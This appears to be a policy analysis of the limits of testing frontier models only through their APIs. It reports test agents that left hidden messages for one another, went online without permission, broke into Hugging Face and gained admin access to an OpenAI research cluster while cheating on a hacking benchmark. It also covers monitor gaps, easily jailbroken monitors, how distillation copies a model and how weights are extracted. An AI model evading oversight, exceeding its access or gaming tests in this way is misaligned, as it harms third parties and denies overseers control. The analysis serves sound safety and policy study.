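METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", in which they pursue goals of their own, such as getting more computing power. David Rein, a tester METR placed inside Anthropic, found overly broad permissions, cloud jobs that no monitor covered, and monitors that were trivial to jailbreak. Rein also found that the models were very bad at key parts of the process.

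### The break-in at Hugging Face

Four months later, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model most responsible, Internal Model 1, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In July, OpenAI (2026) described it as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. The table combines OpenAI's dates with Hugging Face's disclosure and an alert that Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

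| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 12 | During training, an agent left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplies software packages. |
| May 26 | An agent reached the internet without permission. In late May, an internal team saw cases of this and of agents leaving messages. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the agents' message board. On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. |
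| July 4–8 | The agents' activity brought the service down. Staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted cyber tests. Agents then set up a new board and got back online. |
| July 9–10 | An agent took control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Another found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. |
| July 11–12 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. |
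| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose AI was behind it. |
| July 19–21 | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. A new alert led staff to the agents, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement. |

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Of these, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up. The longer they reasoned, the more risks some of them took, and they eventually searched other companies' systems for the solutions.

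The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained test solutions and a limited amount of private data. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset. None of this improved the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer by cheating, but had read online that the test also checked how they got it, which OpenAI's version didn't do. Some agents recognised that the hacking was wrong and refused to join in, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

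Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff detected the intrusion with the help of AI and reconstructed it from more than 17,000 logged events. They found no tampering with the public models and datasets on the site. The company had also reported the attack to law enforcement, and five days later it learned that the attack came from an OpenAI test. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told reporters that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

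OpenAI first said that the test environment was highly isolated and that its own security team had discovered the activity. It disclosed the missed warnings from May and June in its August report. By then, Fortune (2026) had described significant pressure on the company to share more of what it knew.

### What a test through the API could have shown

Outside testers could not have examined Internal Model 1 through the customer API because OpenAI never offered it there. They could test GPT-5.6 Sol, and UK AISI did. OpenAI's July statement cites UK AISI's results as evidence that such models can increasingly sustain long, complex cyber operations. A capability test therefore provided useful advance evidence of what a model of about this size could do.

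A test of the public product would have revealed much less about whether a model would attack a third party unprompted. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. If the rate were 1% in the internal set-up and 0.01% in the product, testers doing 300 runs would have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in the internal set-up, but only a 3% chance in the product. A clean result from the product would correctly indicate that the behaviour is rare when customers use the model, but would greatly understate how often it occurs inside OpenAI.

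Testers can get closer to internal conditions if the developer turns off the filters and the testers supply their own tools for the model. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 this way and observed unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models entered real third-party systems during tests built by one outside partner. The models had no cyber safeguards and were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

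Even the developer, with all the transcripts, had trouble finding these cases, and an outside tester sees only the transcripts of its own runs. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It missed a set that included the fourth, from January 2026, so Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Several causes of the Hugging Face incident were unrelated to how the model answers prompts. A shared service let agents that were supposed to be separate pool their discoveries. OpenAI monitored the chain of thought in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An auditor could have found this gap by asking which activities OpenAI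 monitored, and might also have asked how on-call staff respond to alerts.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

During the incident, the attacking models ran without the safeguards that commercial APIs apply to customers. Those safeguards did hinder the victim, Hugging Face. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their filters blocked its requests for containing real attack commands, so it had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

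### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic calls catastrophic harm from outside use of a misaligned model "unlikely compared with internal usage", at least when the company knows about the misalignment or it appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic also raised its rating of overall misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

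METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. For a March review of an earlier sabotage report (METR, 2026), Anthropic had also given METR other materials. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

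Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

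These conclusions are compatible. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the risk is low whatever its tendencies, so the company doesn't have to prove that it is well aligned. But that argument stops holding once models are capable enough, and the company then needs the evidence that METR found missing.

This gives some support to API-level testing, since capability is what such tests measure best. Outside tests had already helped in a similar case in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR criticised a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It eventually agreed, partly because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the research. Such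 tests are already becoming less able to provide this reassurance, because by June METR's hardest software tasks could no longer put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do.

Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic has since given METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems. More access doesn't always lead to more public evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and indicate what kinds of evidence were missing, so readers know roughly what they are taking on trust. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, which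 suggests that a second group with the same access might have reached a somewhat different view.

### Whether the claim was ever about insiders

I think it is fair to read the equivalence claim as covering only misuse by customers, not the actions of a dishonest employee or a misaligned agent. Wang and colleagues' defence of API testing was about members of the public. On this reading, the Hugging Face incident doesn't refute the claim, because no customer was involved. OpenAI's hundredfold figure even suggests that the protections around the product work well against this behaviour.

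Under this reply, however, premise 1 limits what the claim covers. A developer who relies on the reply can't also present an API-level result as evidence that a model's overall risk is low, or that the model is safe to use inside the company. Internal Model 1 had no customers, so an estimate based on API misuse would have put its expected harm at zero. The reply also doesn't support waiting until just before release to bring in outside testers, because staff and agents may have been using the model for months by then.

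Events inside the company can also undermine test results about customers' use of a model, because an agent that could copy the weights or alter the classifiers could change the system that the testers examined. In July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data or its products.

### Legal duties

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must address internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The EU's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, so they may not cover a research prototype with no customers.

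To meet both sets of rules, OpenAI applies the risk assessments in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to models it has released. For the risk that a model circumvents oversight, OpenAI also applies them "in some cases internally", but it doesn't say which cases. It is therefore unclear whether a prototype like Internal Model 1 would get a full assessment before staff used it.

The framework covers severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and the Hugging Face break-in did far less damage. Under the EU rules, a serious incident can oblige OpenAI to update its report on a covered model, but that update comes after the incident and helps mainly with the next model.

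Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". According to Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework by saying that the company needs flexibility. Anthropic does review models before deploying them internally, as its August report describes, but if Calvin is right, the framework doesn't oblige it to continue.

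## Later open release and copying through the API

Controls on staff, agents and thieves don't help if the developer later publishes the weights, as some do. Rivals can also train their own models on a closed model's answers and publish the result. Either would violate premise 5's assumption that the model and its capabilities stay closed. In the earlier sum over routes, both count towards h₅, the harm that a later release or copy adds beyond what attackers could already do.

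### Closed models that later became open

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has done this at least twice. It trained Grok-1 by October 2023 and published the weights the following March, as Willison (2024) noted in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*. Its top model of 2024 followed in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. Musk promised then that Grok 3 would be next, in about six months. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that he repeated the promise in February 2026, but an online post, *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open sourcing Grok 3*, describes the model as still mostly behind xAI's own interfaces after the deadline.

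The Chinese company Moonshot AI planned a much shorter delay for Kimi K3. It launched the model on July 16, 2026, and intended to publish the weights 11 days later, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

| Model | Closed from | Weights published | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-1 | October 2023 (trained) | March 2024 | About 5 months |
| Grok 2 | 2024 | August 2025 | About a year |
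| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Promised for about February 2026, then missed | Over a year |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | Planned for July 27, 2026 | 11 days |

There is no public record of xAI testing Grok-1 or Grok 2 for dangerous abilities before it published the weights. xAI had also not fine-tuned the released version of Grok-1 for any particular task, so even a careful test of the Grok chatbot would have covered a different version.

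The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before the model's planned release. It covered only hacking, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run.

### What lapses on release

Someone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards, just as someone who steals the weights can. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the developer's usual controls, such as monitoring and withdrawal, as "lost permanently" once the weights are released.

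If Anthropic published the weights that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share, the 6,700 prompts that 10a Labs tried against Fable would become almost irrelevant, because people who downloaded the weights wouldn't have to use the system that 10a Labs tested. The ExploitBench score with the filters off would still be useful as a lower bound. The attackers' limit would rise from C, the prompt-only ceiling, to W.

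A developer also can't take back an open release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Licences are little help either, because an attacker can ignore terms such as Grok 2's ban on using the model to train other large models.

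The main exception is knowledge that the model never learned. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes joint research in which removing harmful material from the training data was over ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added afterwards. If a closed model lacks biological knowledge because such material was removed, test results showing this should remain partly valid after its weights are released. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out that results vary between implementations, and they consider it an open question whether the method can work for hacking, where the dangerous skills overlap with those that defenders need.

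### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company that wants to copy a closed model's abilities might proceed like this:

1. It opens many accounts, through resellers if the developer bars it from using the model.
2. It writes or generates prompts that exercise the skills it wants, such as fixing bugs.
3. It collects the answers, along with any reasoning the API shows.
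4. It throws out poor answers, for example code that fails its tests.
5. It trains the student to reproduce the rest.

For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the last step adjusts the student's weights to reduce this sum:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, and the sum runs over all n tokens. L falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. A copier who could see the teacher's probabilities for every possible token would learn more from each answer, but the text alone is enough to train the student. Students learn substantially more from step-by-step reasoning than from final answers, which is one reason developers hide the raw chain of thought.

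Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't always work. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that the security firm Xint found that a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations, let researchers move reasoning traces between models. This could make it cheaper to distil a rival.

Distillation is an exception to the equivalence claim, even though the copier only prompts the model, as premise 2 assumes. None of the answers has to be harmful, so testers who checked each one for dangerous content might find nothing. Yet together the answers could give the student model much of the teacher's programming skill, which somebody could then use for hacking.

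### Documented campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives Anthropic's breakdown.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Skills targeted |
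| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, chain of thought |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, coordinating tools |

That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might well reach. The number of accounts also matters for ordinary misuse. In the earlier example about bans, an attacker needed 500 accounts to make 10,000 attempts, which looked expensive. These laboratories apparently managed to get almost 50 times as many accounts, though they have more money than most criminals.

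Buying the answers is cheap by the standards of AI development. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), gives the list price of Claude Fable 5 as $50 per million tokens. If 16 million answers averaged 2,000 tokens each (an invented figure), they would total 32 billion tokens and cost $1.6 million at that price.

OpenAI made a similar accusation that February, in a memo to the US House Select Committee on China. It alleged that DeepSeek had used disguised third-party routes to reach OpenAI's models and extract their outputs.

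In July, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Fable 5 had come out only in June, and US export restrictions had kept foreign users from it for part of the time before K3 launched on July 16. If Kratsios is right, a copier can make use of a new model within about six weeks of its release. The government still defended open-weight models and called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

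All these accusations come from competitors or from a government with an interest in the outcome. Anthropic's figures measure how much the laboratories queried Claude, not how much their models improved as a result. The laboratories could have built good models without distillation, so its contribution is hard to estimate.

### What a copy inherits

Kimi K3 is a useful case because it is much better at some things than at others. At launch it beat Fable 5 in a front-end coding comparison and finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in a broad ranking of text models. It did much worse at hacking. The table combines the institutes' results with figures from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

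| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the pattern. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about offensive hacking, so answers collected from Claude would contain few good examples of it. The institutes tested the American models with those filters off, so their results in the table include abilities that a copier could hardly have seen.

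This is plausible, but GLM-5.2 is evidence against it. That model did even worse, and it comes from a different company, Z.ai, which neither Anthropic (in its February post) nor Kratsios accused. Perhaps Chinese developers train their models less on exploits, or advanced hacking takes longer to catch up on than web design. A fair test would be to train two student models, one on answers collected with the filters on and the other with them off.

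If the hypothesis is right, API safeguards also limit what rivals can copy, and a good result in a safeguard test is mildly reassuring about this route. But a rival can train the missing skills into its copy. Success at hacking challenges can be checked automatically, so a student model that programs well could learn to write exploits through reinforcement learning, without the teacher model. K3 was also capable of some harm as it stood. It completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits.

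A copy does not come with the teacher's filters, monitoring or account rules. It also doesn't have the teacher's weights, so the teacher's C and W are not limits on it. Because it has its own training, it can be worse or better than the teacher at any particular task.

An attacker can also try to extract a model's weights through its API, but this has been much less successful so far. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes an attack that recovers a model's last layer. This layer multiplies a list of d internal numbers by a large matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the vocabulary is far larger than d, the scores can vary in only d independent ways. An attacker who collects scores for enough prompts can work out d and then the matrix, up to a change of coordinates. The attack recovered this layer from two small OpenAI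 models for under $20, but one layer out of many is far from a working copy. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack.

### How far behind open models are

Whether or not anyone copies them, closed models don't keep their lead for long. UK AISI measures open models' lag by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. CAISI has estimated the lag from a suite of benchmarks, and Epoch AI from an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, and Hugging Face's autumn report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), used a composite leaderboard.

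| Estimate from | Measure | Open models | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| CAISI | Suite of benchmarks | DeepSeek V4-Pro (tested April 2026) | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities index | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
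| Mozilla | Length of task | Published September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Hugging Face, in 凤凰网 | Composite leaderboard | Published November 2026 | 2–5 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro was 5 months behind on UK AISI's short tasks and 8 months behind on CAISI's benchmarks, which shows how much the estimate depends on the method. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that measuring all past models with a single set of benchmarks is a mistake.

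The lag has probably shrunk from the 6 to 10 months that UK AISI estimated for hacking during most of 2025, and Mozilla's figures imply that it will shrink further. By those figures, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. But the length for open models doubles every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about 11 months if both rates continued. I wouldn't put much weight on that projection, because a few unusual releases could change either rate.

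A dangerous ability that testers find behind an API may soon exist without safeguards, whoever releases it. If open models lag by 4 to 7 months, one would match Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. Open models may take longer to catch up in hacking. UK AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether they will repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In July, K3 was still far from doing so.

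Open models may also be cheaper for attackers. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 70 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the weaker model.

This makes capability tests with the filters off more valuable, even for a model that will never be released, because they give a warning of what attackers may later be able to do that safeguard tests don't. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders who can use the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar.

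### Retesting before a release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test the model again, this time as someone with the weights might use it. UK AISI recommends full-access audits and considers tests with malicious fine-tuning a crucial step before an open release. OpenAI ran such fine-tuning tests on gpt-oss. The months a model spends behind an API can also help, since the developer can watch how people misuse it and change its release plans.

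I think this answers the objection for deliberate releases by a careful company, because the API-level result only has to stay valid until the next test. But nothing guarantees that there will be one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable tests. The eleven-day gap that Moonshot planned for K3 is also shorter than the 20 business days that the EU Code treats as a minimum for most outside tests. A retest by the original developer doesn't address copies, because the company that trains a copy decides when to release it.

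### Old models and the moving baseline

Releasing an old model may add little risk if better open models already exist, because an attacker who wants the best one can use those instead. This was probably true of Grok 2. By the time xAI released it, newer Chinese models such as Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V3.1 were the leading open models, according to Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months*.

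The reply holds when the delay before release is clearly longer than the lag. If open models match a leading closed model after 4 to 7 months, a developer that waits a year publishes a model that is 5 to 8 months out of date. A developer that waits 11 days may publish the strongest open model available, as Moonshot did with K3, judging by the institutes' hacking tests. Even a model with a mediocre overall ranking could contain more biology knowledge than its rivals if their developers filtered the training data and its own developer didn't.

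OpenAI used a version of this added-risk argument for gpt-oss, concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline for this comparison can keep rising. Suppose developers may release any model that scores at most 5 points above the best open one on a test of dangerous skills, and the best now scores 50. Six releases could raise the best score to 80 without any of them breaking the rule. The baseline can rise even faster if developers also compare their models with closed ones, whose safeguards keep most attackers from using those skills. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" threshold, avoids this problem, but a developer that respects it may find that a competitor has already exceeded it.

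### A rival's model

The last reply is that a rival's open model is not a risk of the model being tested. If Z.ai publishes a dangerous model that it built independently, the resulting harm should not count toward Fable's h₅, because it would have happened even if Anthropic had kept Fable off the market.

Copying weakens this reply, because the closed model then helped to build the open one and made it arrive sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would have taken seven months to match the closed model without help, but did so in four by distilling it. The closed model's h₅ should then include the extra harm done in the three months saved. If the rival would never have matched the closed model without distilling it, h₅ should include all the extra harm from the open model. Nobody outside the rival's company can measure this well, because it depends on the model the rival would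 have trained without distilling.

Even when the reply is right, it covers only what one developer is responsible for. A government that wants to know when hospitals will face attacks from unrestricted models has to consider every developer's models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that when one company considers a model too dangerous to open, another can publish it "with minimal evaluation". For that government, the most useful result from testing a closed model may be its score with the filters off, together with an estimate of how many months somebody else will take to match it.
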